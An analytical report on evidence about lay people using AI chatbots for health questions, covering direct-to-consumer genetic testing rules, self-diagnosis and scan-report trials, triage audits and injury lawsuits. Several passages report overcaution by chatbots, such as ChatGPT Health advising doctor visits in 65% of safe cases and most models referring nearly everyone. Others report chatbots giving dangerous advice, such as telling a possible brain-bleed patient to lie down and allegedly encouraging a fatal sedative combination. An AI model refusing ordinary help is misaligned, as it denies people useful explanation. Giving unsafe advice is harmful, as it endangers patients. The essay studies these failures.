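Robert Green, who had led REVEAL, and the law professor Nita Farahany objected in *Nature* that the FDA was acting on speculation. They argued that studies of more than 5,000 people showed little distress and little inappropriate treatment. For instance, fewer than 1% of customers in two surveys had changed a prescription drug because of their results without first consulting a doctor. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the FDA, accused the agency of "trying to regulate mental responses" to accurate data, according to AJMC's *FDA to Permit Marketing of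 Direct-to-Consumer Tests for Genetic Health Risks*.

George Annas and the physician Sherman Elias replied that the FDA had only required companies to show that their tests work as claimed, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. They were right about this. The evidence that customers stayed calm does not rebut the letter, which never mentions distress and would apply equally to a woman who was calm because a test had wrongly cleared her. Green and Farahany's figures on prescriptions are more relevant, but more than half a million people had bought such tests, so even a rate below 1% could have meant thousands of people changing their medicines without consulting a doctor.

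Gottlieb's phrase "accurate science" also assumes an accuracy the company had not yet proved. *Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing*, a systematic review, describes a comparison in which two companies' risk predictions for the same five people agreed half the time or less. The companies' measurements were mostly sound, but their interpretation was weaker. In another comparison, three companies got similar readings of one person's DNA but gave quite different risks for some diseases, possibly because they used different variants in their calculations.

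A genetic test can mislead a customer even when it detects a variant correctly. Researchers often estimate how dangerous a variant is by studying families in which many people are ill. *Sharing behavior and health care utilization following direct-to-consumer genetic testing* notes that a "disease-causing variant" is often much less predictive in someone with no family history of the disease. A customer who assumes her risk is as high as it is in those families might have surgery she doesn't need.

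The FDA had good reason to demand proof, but less reason to stop every health report until it had that proof. A false BRCA result can lead a woman to have her breasts removed, while a mistaken report about a minor trait does her almost no harm. The FDA's later rules distinguish between such risks.

### How the FDA let the reports return

About two years after the order, 23andMe relaunched tests for variants that healthy parents can pass on to their children, and told Citeline that working with the FDA had improved its quality control and its communication with customers. In April 2017 the agency authorised risk reports for ten conditions, which customers could get without first seeing a doctor (Brennan 2017, *FDA Approves First DTC Tests Evaluating Genetic Risk Information*). One was the APOE report for Alzheimer's, so Americans could now buy, without counselling, much the same information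 that REVEAL's participants had received only after a 90-minute session.

The FDA authorised 23andMe's report on three BRCA variants a year later, in March 2018, according to *23andMe Scores FDA Nod for First DTC Genetic Test on Cancer Risk* (Mulero, 2018). All three variants are most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. The agency also authorised a report on how customers' bodies process medicines. According to the FDA's announcement, the label on that report must warn customers not to stop or change a medicine because of it. 23andMe had to show that the test was accurate and that ordinary customers understood the report.

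The FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* sets out different requirements according to the risk of each kind of test:

| Test sold directly to consumers | What the FDA requires before sale |
|---|---|
| Variants that parents could pass on | No review, but the company must follow set rules |
| Risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's | Review of a company's first test; most later ones need none |
| Inherited risk of cancer | Review |
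| How the body processes medicines | Review |
| Ancestry and low-risk wellness | Generally no review |

For the tests it reviews, the FDA checks whether a consumer can understand the report without a health professional's help. This addresses the fear of misunderstanding by improving the explanation, much as a soft paternalist would recommend. For example, the three-variant BRCA report must state that a negative result does not rule out other dangerous variants.

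The original order had a drawback, because customers could still download their raw data and look for an explanation elsewhere. *Polygenic risk scores* describes unregulated third-party websites that interpret such data and differ in the risks they report and the cautions they give. Nobody seems to have measured how many people used these sites because of the order. But if a restriction limits explanations and still lets people have their data, at least some of them will turn to a worse source.

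Neither the trials nor the 2013 letter dealt with privacy, which turned out to be a serious problem. A breach in 2023 exposed 23andMe customers' genetic data, and the company later went bankrupt. In October 2026 California announced a $6 million settlement over the breach, subject to court approval (*Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026). People who paste genetic results into a chatbot take a similar risk, even if the answer they get is good.

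### Applying this to chatbots

REVEAL is good evidence that screened volunteers can cope with frightening information when somebody explains it well. It is much weaker evidence about how anxious people cope when they read a result alone, with or without a chatbot's help.

The FDA's method of checking explanations would be hard to apply to a chatbot. 23andMe's reports were fixed texts, so the company could test each one on consumers before selling it. A chatbot writes a new answer every time, so its developer can test only a sample. Suppose the daughter of the man with pancreatic cancer takes the three-variant BRCA test, gets a negative result and asks a chatbot whether she can stop worrying. A good answer would say that the test misses most BRCA variants and that her father's cancer is a reason to ask a doctor about fuller testing, while a bad one would just treat the result as good news.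 The studies of genetic disclosure don't show which answer she would get, because professionals prepared the explanation in nearly all of them.

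## Experiments in which lay people use AI for health questions

A chatbot capable of giving the right answer may still fail to help a user who leaves out an important symptom, misreads the reply or doesn't believe it. Audits in which researchers type in the questions themselves can't detect these problems, so some researchers have run experiments with lay users. The results are fairly encouraging for explaining scan reports, but much less so for self-diagnosis from symptoms.

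### The Oxford trial of self-diagnosis

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran the best-known experiment on self-diagnosis, with 1,298 adults in the UK. It worked as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance.
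2. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.
3. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS).
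4. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. For each one they chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least one of these conditions was on the doctors' list.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average but chose the right level of care in only 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose care about as well as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which means it named one in between 40% and 50% of cases.

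For a patient, choosing the right place to get care usually matters more than naming the disease. The chatbots made no detectable difference to that choice, but with 600 answers per group the trial could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points for any one model. In an online summary, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. This fits the results for naming conditions but overstates those for choosing care. Chatbot users and the control group both tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, even though one might expect cautious AI companies to build chatbots that send everybody to hospital.

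### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched every conversation for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where things went wrong.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

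In about 31% of cases the model never mentioned a relevant condition. In at least another third it mentioned one, but the participant's final answer included no relevant condition.

To understand these failures, the researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. Several participants mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

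Two participants described the same case of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistent answers to very similar messages. GPT-4o had some reason to answer differently, because sudden onset is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. But the symptoms that both participants described can also be signs of meningitis, so telling anyone with them to lie down was dangerous.

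The participants are harder to blame for what happened after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A lay user who gets two or three possible diseases from a chatbot has little basis for choosing between them unless the chatbot explains which fits best and why.

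Some of the loss probably comes from the experiment's design. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for relevant conditions. Participants could ask anything, and someone who only asks where to go may get a good answer that doesn't name a disease. Participants also earned £2.25 for playing a patient, had no pain of their own to describe, and couldn't answer a model's question about a symptom the scenario didn't mention. Real patients know more about their symptoms and care more about the answer, but they may also be frightened or confused.

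The models are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have become far more capable since. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether real users will benefit. There is some reason for doubt, because a model's score on medical exam questions about the same conditions poorly predicted how well people did with its help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

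Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by another language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tests its chatbot only on exam questions and simulated patients could therefore badly overestimate how much it helps people.

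The control group's experience is also out of date. In autumn 2024 few people saw AI summaries in their search results, and those who searched often ended up on the NHS website. Someone who searches for symptoms now may well read an AI-written answer first, so repeating the trial today would partly mean comparing one AI with another.

### Letting the AI ask the questions

If users leave out important symptoms, the obvious remedy is for the AI to ask about them. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this on people with real symptoms. The researchers, most of them at Google, recruited American users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The app randomly assigned each of them to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini:

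- A plain chatbot, with instructions only to stick to health and to list possible diagnoses.
- A chatbot that asked a fixed set of the questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptoms began, where they are and what makes them worse.
- A chatbot that covered the same topics but could skip irrelevant questions.
- A chatbot that chose its own questions and updated its list of diagnoses after every reply.
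- A chatbot that chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end.

A list of five possible diagnoses counted as correct if it included the one that the participant reported getting from a health professional. The four versions that interviewed the user differed from the plain chatbot only in their instructions, but all did better, by a large average margin of 27.57%. The two that asked doctors' standard questions were correct in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions were correct in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that the plain chatbot was correct in about 59% of cases if the 27.57% is a relative gain, or about 47% if it means percentage points.

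This supports Bean and colleagues' explanation of why the models often failed to suggest the right condition. It doesn't show whether users can pick the right condition from the AI's list, because Breda and colleagues scored the list and not what the user concluded from it. If Fitbit users chose from those lists as poorly as the Oxford participants chose from theirs, much of the gain would not benefit them.

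Breda and colleagues also compared SymptomAI with doctors, using 517 conversations. Two family physicians read each conversation with the AI's diagnoses removed, and each listed five diagnoses of their own. A third physician then ranked all three lists without knowing their source. SymptomAI's list came first in more than half of cases, compared with the third expected by chance. It was also more likely than the physicians' lists to include the diagnosis the patient had reported (odds ratio 2.56). The physicians did about as well as SymptomAI when they felt confident in their lists, but worse when they were unsure.

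The comparison was fair in that everyone worked from the same conversation, but the physicians couldn't ask their own questions, examine the patient or look anything up, which put them at a disadvantage. The result is good evidence that the AI interprets a written conversation better than these three physicians did, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform a doctor seeing the patient in person.

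The reported diagnoses are another weakness. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, gave a usable one. Some had received it before they talked to the AI and may have described their symptoms in their doctor's terms, which would have made the AI's task easier. Others saw a doctor afterwards and may have mentioned what the AI had suggested. Both would inflate SymptomAI's measured accuracy, although misremembered diagnoses would lower it. The Fitbit sample is probably a smaller problem, since accuracy was only slightly lower (72.6% against 77.7%) among 1,509 people from a general survey panel.

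Every participant used AI, so the trial can't show whether any of them were better off than with a search engine. The Oxford trial had that comparison but used older models that relied on participants to volunteer their symptoms. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which some participants use a current model that interviews them and others do whatever they would have done without it.

### Newer trials

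One large trial could have provided part of that comparison. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults, who each read one of 48 short cases and guessed the cause and how soon the patient needed care. They then used either DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, or a search engine, and answered again. Because everyone answered twice, the researchers can count how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after using each tool. AI Analytics lists the trial as finished in July 2025, but the team doesn't appear to have published any results.

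The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. This difference could bias the results, which have not yet appeared. Talking to a chatbot may take longer, which would justify a longer cut-off. But if the stricter cut-off removed more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group than from the search group, it would make DeepSeek look better than it is.

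Two other recent trials involved patients who were about to see a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, in the days before an urgent care appointment. Supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. This is reassuring, but even if 3% of conversations with the system needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 100 did. The study also had no comparison group.

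Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. All participants used Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as a plain chatbot or with instructions to ask about the visit, explain what was likely to happen and draw up questions for the doctor. Among those who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after using the version with instructions, compared with 57.0% after using the plain one. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated both versions about equally safe, but judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of conversations with the instructed version and 50.6% with the plain one.

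The clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with the patients' ratings, so people who feel well prepared may not be. The researchers had told the plain chatbot not to give medical advice or diagnoses, which may have made it less useful than the chatbots people normally use. They also excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a known mental health disorder or sexually transmitted infection. Patients may be especially reluctant to discuss these subjects with a doctor, so the trial can't show whether AI would help where the need is perhaps greatest.

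### Explaining a scan report

A patient who has a written report doesn't need to know which symptoms to mention, because the report already contains the findings. But radiologists write these reports for other doctors. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT* (2025), a German team tested whether AI could help 200 cancer patients understand the reports from routine CT scans done to check on their disease. The team alternated between giving patients the standard report and giving them a version that Llama 3.3 had simplified and a radiologist had reviewed.

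The simplified reports cut the median reading time from seven minutes to two and lowered the reading level from that of a university student to roughly that of a 14-year-old. Patients who got them had about 13 times the odds of rating their understanding of the report higher. The effect is very large, but patients rated their own understanding and knew which kind of report they had. People often think they have understood a text because it was easy to read, and nobody tested whether these patients had understood theirs.

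The radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the AI's versions, including severe errors in 4%. They found omissions in 7%, including severe ones in 4%, and inappropriate additions in 3%. A severe error could lead a cancer patient to believe that a tumour has shrunk when it has grown. Philipp Prucker, the trial's first author, said in The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) that language models "are no substitute for medical staff". The team advises patients not to have a chatbot simplify their reports without a doctor's help.

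That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A patient who follows it may have to read the original report alone, and the trial didn't measure how often patients seriously misread original reports. If more than a few per cent of patients do, an unchecked AI version could still leave patients better informed on average. A radiologist's check is clearly better than none, but a patient who opens a report on a Friday evening usually can't get one.

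Serious errors may also be rarer than the CT trial suggests. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. It found errors of any kind in 7.2% of reports and clinically significant ones in 0.9%, though the second figure comes from only two studies. The CT trial's 4% is based on about four reports out of a hundred, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. In the review, clinicians rated the accuracy of GPT-4's versions at an average of 4.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.09 for the older GPT-3.5's, so current models probably make fewer mistakes than most of those reviewed.

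Patients and other lay readers in these studies rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 and of the simplified ones at 4.04. Smaller trials with real patients had mostly similar results. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients compared original reports with AI summaries without knowing which was which. They rated the summaries as easier to understand, especially for complicated cases, and about equally trustworthy. Results were less clear in a trial with 99 patients, described in AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*. Patients reported understanding more when they got a version of the report from Scanslated, a commercial service, with or without a summary by Gemini. AuntMinnie mentions no such gain for patients who got only the Gemini summary, but a trial with about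 25 people in each group could easily have missed one.

### Effects on tested understanding and anxiety

Two larger experiments tested people's understanding and also asked about anxiety. Both used online volunteers who had to imagine that the report was theirs.

*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026) randomly assigned 803 people to read either a brain scan report or a version that ChatGPT had simplified. Those who read the simplified version scored 5.78 out of 7 on a quiz about the report, compared with 5.61 for those who read the original, a small gain of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The participants had little room to improve, since more than 80% had a university degree and those who read the original already got four-fifths of the answers right. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who struggle with medical language.

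Anxiety was almost identical in the two groups, at 3.24 and 3.23. But people who understood the report better were slightly more anxious, and the researchers conclude that clear language may not be enough to relieve the emotional burden. This correlation is weak (0.18) and may reflect how carefully people took the survey. Participants earned 25 cents, and those who hurried would have scored badly on the quiz and had little reason to worry about a report they had barely read. The comparison between the two groups is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned a version. It gives no sign that clearer reports make people more anxious, so it does not support withholding explanations to prevent distress.

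RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes the other experiment, by Juan Serna and colleagues in San Francisco. In it, 1,815 American adults read three lung cancer screening reports, each followed by a ChatGPT summary that a radiologist had checked. One report found no cancer, one found no cancer but several other abnormalities, and one was highly suspicious for cancer. After reading the summaries, people understood the reports better and felt less anxious, and more of them said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of contacting their doctor the same day.

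According to *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, anxiety fell even for the report that suggested cancer. People who rated their own English as poor gained the most in understanding, and their anxiety fell more than that of other participants. A refusal would probably hurt these people most. Even with the summaries, some participants chose the wrong next step for the more serious reports, and many wanted to know more about urgency, risks and prognosis.

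The two experiments may have found different results for anxiety because only the lung study showed people both versions of a report. Everyone in that study read the original first, so their anxiety may have fallen partly because they had a second chance to take in the findings. The study had no comparison group that read the original twice, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI. In the brain scan trial, each person saw only one version, so nobody could feel relieved that the findings were less serious than the original made them sound. The lung study is less rigorous but closer to real life, since a patient who asks a chatbot about a report has usually tried to read it first.

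### Why explanation is easier than diagnosis

When someone asks a chatbot about symptoms, the answer depends on what they think to mention, which is where many of the Oxford participants went wrong. If the man with pancreatic cancer had asked about his tiredness and back pain before he was diagnosed, but not mentioned his weight loss, the chatbot might have suggested a harmless cause, and nothing in the conversation would have revealed the mistake. When his daughter later pastes his CT report into a chatbot, a radiologist has already examined the images and written down what they show. The chatbot only has to put the report into plain language, and a doctor can check its answer against the report.

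This is a good reason to be more cautious about self-diagnosis than about explaining a known result. A rule that treats all health questions alike would either allow too much diagnosis or block much useful explanation. Even for self-diagnosis, the evidence favours having the AI ask better questions rather than refuse. SymptomAI became much more accurate when it interviewed people, and the Oxford trial found no sign that chatbots led participants to worse choices of care.

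The distinction is less clear for prognosis, which many of the lung study's participants wanted to know about. A chatbot that explains "borderline resectable" is only translating the report. If the daughter asks whether her father will have surgery, the answer also depends on his general health and on how he responds to chemotherapy, which the report may not cover. Her question about survival falls between the two, because the diagnosis is known and the general figures are public, but applying them to her father requires details she may leave out. A chatbot could give the general figures and ask for the stage of the cancer before being more specific. None of these trials measured how well people understand such answers.

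The trials also provide little evidence about the way most people probably use AI to understand a report, which is to paste it into a chatbot and ask follow-up questions. None of the 38 studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed had patients use AI on their own reports. Follow-up questions could clear up misunderstandings, but they could also lead the chatbot to speculate beyond what is in the report.

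### The missing comparison with refusal

None of these experiments had a group whose questions the AI refused to answer. The people who read only the original scan reports are the closest comparison, because a patient whose chatbot declines to explain a report still has the report. Judging by the CT trial, patients refused an explanation would need several more minutes to read the report and would feel they understood much less. The brain scan trial suggests that well-educated readers would lose very little. But the participants only had to read a document and answer questions about it, whereas a real patient could search the web, try another chatbot or ring the clinic.

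In the Oxford trial, the control group could use other sources and did better at naming conditions than the people with chatbots. If a chatbot in 2024 had declined to diagnose British users and sent them to the NHS website, they might have been slightly better informed. This is the best experimental evidence in favour of a restriction, but it covers only self-diagnosis with old models. The control group also had to give an answer, whereas someone at home whose chatbot declines to help may give up. People in other countries may not have a website as good as the NHS's.

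Researchers could test refusal directly. They could recruit people who have just received a test result and randomly assign each person a chatbot that explains it, one that declines and refers them to their doctor, or one that replies in generalities. A few days later they could ask what each person understood, how they felt and whom they had contacted. Clinicians would have to watch for urgent cases, as AMIE's supervisors did. Keeping in touch with participants might be harder, since Tan and colleagues received follow-up reports for only 95 of their 866 conversations.

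## Audits of AI health answers and reports of injury

The participants in the Oxford trial were only playing patients, so a bad answer couldn't injure them, and evidence that AI health answers hurt real users has to come from other sources. In an audit, researchers put questions to chatbots and experts grade the answers. This shows how often answers are bad but not whether anyone follows them. Case reports and lawsuits describe people who apparently did follow a bad answer, but they can't show how often that happens.

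### The BMJ Open audit

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues collected 250 chatbot answers, only two of them refusals, for an audit published in the journal BMJ Open. They asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The researchers called an answer problematic if a lay user who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

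The audit doesn't show how often ordinary health questions get bad answers, because the researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. One question, reported in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. A chatbot that simply names an amount has accepted the false premise that raw milk is good for you. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Tiller's team acknowledges that its approach may have exaggerated the problem. Still, someone who has heard that raw milk is healthy might well ask how much to drink, so the audit does provide some evidence about the answers that already misinformed users might get.

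The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. A woman asking about her father's pancreatic cancer was therefore probably less likely to get a bad answer than an athlete asking how to build muscle.

Questions that patients might ordinarily ask seem to produce fewer dangerous answers. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older chatbots answered patients' requests for medical advice. Depending on the chatbot, 22–43% of the answers were problematic and 5–13% were unsafe. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots on a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers were partly inaccurate or misleading, but none met the researchers' criterion for potentially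 harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave all eight, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Models have improved a great deal since February 2025, but comparing these audits would exaggerate the improvement, because bad advice about a wrist injury is rarely fatal.

None of the audits graded what people would otherwise have read. Someone who searches the web for the benefits of raw milk may well land on a seller's page. If half of the pages people find this way are also problematic, they are no safer when a chatbot refuses to answer.

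### The ChatGPT Health stress test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how well it recognised emergencies (Ramaswamy, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The team wrote 60 short descriptions of patients and made 16 versions of each, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting descriptions, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. It chose too low a level of care for 52% of emergencies.

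That percentage covers only two illnesses. The paper's supplement shows that ChatGPT Health was wrong in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and in five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After a reviewer questioned the small sample, the team added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 answers about these four illnesses. Across all six, it underrated the emergency in 17% of answers.

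Even the 17% depends on which emergencies the team chose. A more useful finding is that ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but did badly on an illness that was gradually getting worse. In the asthma case, it identified an early sign of respiratory failure but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The reviewer also pointed out that the 16 versions of each vignette mostly got the same answer, so the 960 answers amount to far fewer independent tests.

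ChatGPT Health also advised seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home. The share was 95% when the vignette gave only symptoms and no measurements. Overcaution is safer than missing an emergency, but unnecessary appointments take time and money, and people who can't get one may worry needlessly for weeks.

The team also checked whether a crisis alert appeared when people described suicidal thoughts. It appeared erratically, in 16 of 96 answers to people who had mentioned a method (17%) and in 25 of 128 answers to people who had not (20%). In one scenario it appeared every time until the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs, after which it never appeared. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior researcher Girish Nadkarni says that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk",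 appearing more reliably for people at lower risk, but the difference between 17% and 20% barely supports this. Answers without the alert may still have conveyed enough urgency, since ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency in only one of 64 answers to psychiatric cases with a single right answer.

### Whether the answer format caused the misses

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Before publication, the reviewer had objected that real users don't restrict a chatbot to a one-letter answer, and that it might hedge if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy's team accepted this as a limitation, but argued that real users were unlikely to get better results because the study's vignettes were unusually clear and complete.

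Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection twice. In their first study, posted in March, they attributed much of the failure to the forced letter. Five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when they answered patient-style messages freely, but the researchers used 17 scenarios of their own and changed several things at once. They then ran the original 60 vignettes through six leading models in four formats, and the result reversed. The table shows how often these models underrated the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

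| Wording of the case | Model must pick a letter | Model answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Forcing the models to pick a letter therefore made them look safer. But the free answers were better than the 50% suggests. When the ketoacidosis vignette gave only symptoms, the models typically said it looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no letter for "today", so the AI judges that scored the answers often counted this advice as seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. A physician who reviewed two of the free answers about these emergencies considered both safe.

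The 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, even though the simple version of the objection is wrong. The same six models underrated between 17% and 50% of the same cases, depending on how the researchers asked and scored the question, so Ramaswamy's team can't treat 52% as a minimum for real use. The reply also doesn't show that ChatGPT Health catches emergencies reliably, because the product apparently ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model that the reply didn't test on these vignettes.

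The models also did badly on one asthma vignette in every format. With the original prompt, only four of 12 answers recommended that the patient go to an emergency department. Whether the other eight were mistakes depends partly on a disputed medical judgment. Ramaswamy's physicians thought the patient needed emergency care, but the physician who checked the reply did not.

Both tests also stopped after a single answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient hadn't yet said, such as a blood sugar reading. In real use the patient could check and reply, which might improve the advice, although many of the Oxford participants never supplied important details.

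Even the answers that Ramaswamy's team scored as dangerous told patients to see a doctor within two days. A chatbot that declined to discuss symptoms would have given the patient with asthma less guidance than that. These tests support improving the advice, and perhaps sending people with worsening breathlessness to hospital by default, but they don't support refusing to answer.

### Disclaimers and referrals

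A common safeguard against wrong answers is to tell the user to see a professional. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) measured how often chatbots do this. In July 2025, 227 real questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms were each put to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to see a professional, though in some cases only if the symptoms persisted or got worse. More urgent questions generally got more urgent advice. Only four of the 160 answers to the most urgent questions lacked a plain recommendation to see a doctor.

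In contrast, Tiller's team found few caveats in the answers it graded. The questions probably explain the difference, since a chatbot has an obvious reason to mention a doctor when someone describes a symptom but not when someone asks whether 5G causes cancer.

If a chatbot sends almost everyone to a doctor, users can't tell from the referral whether they need one. A doctor and a psychologist judged that online advice was enough at first for 77 of the 227 questions, but GPT-4o, Claude and Grok mostly recommended seeing a doctor for those too.

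The warnings may not change what people do, either. Reis cites one study in which disclaimers had little effect and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a professional. The reviewer of Ramaswamy's paper cited research suggesting that people follow AI medical advice about equally often whether it is good or bad. Reis did not check whether the advice was correct, so an answer that recommended something dangerous and then mentioned a doctor would have scored well.

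### The man who poisoned himself with bromide

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors describe treating a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online. He came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood contained more than 200 times the normal upper limit for bromide, which confirmed bromide poisoning. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

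ChatGPT's role is less certain. The man said he had consulted it and read that bromide can replace chloride. His doctors never saw the conversation and think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The Jerusalem Post reported as fact that ChatGPT had suggested the swap.

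Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by citing its terms of service, which say that ChatGPT is not for treating health conditions. The company also told The Jerusalem Post that it trains its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. Neither the terms nor the training would have helped much here, since the man seems to have thought of his diet as a personal experiment rather than treatment.

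Refusing to answer would not have been a sensible remedy. Chemistry students have good reason to ask what can replace chloride, and a filter for medical advice might not classify the question as medical. If ChatGPT had asked what the substitute was for, or added that bromide is poisonous to eat, the man might never have tried it, and other users would have lost almost nothing.

### Lawsuits over drugs, medicines and a missed emergency

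Lawsuits are weaker evidence than case reports because plaintiffs choose which parts of a conversation to quote and defendants may dispute what caused the injury.

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an accidental drug overdose in May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take a prescription sedative to treat nausea from a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and that the two, combined with alcohol, killed him.

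Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* adds that, on the parents' account, ChatGPT at first refused to answer their son's questions about drugs. If so, the refusal did not stop him from asking again. If ChatGPT had kept refusing, it would not have encouraged him, which might have saved his life, but it would not have warned him either. People who intend to take drugs need to know that taking sedatives, opioids and alcohol together can stop their breathing, and a chatbot can tell them this while declining to help them choose a combination.

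Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* reports that the family is also asking the court to pause ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched it eight months after Nelson died. Pausing it would take away explanations from many people who have never asked about recreational drugs, and they might ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions instead.

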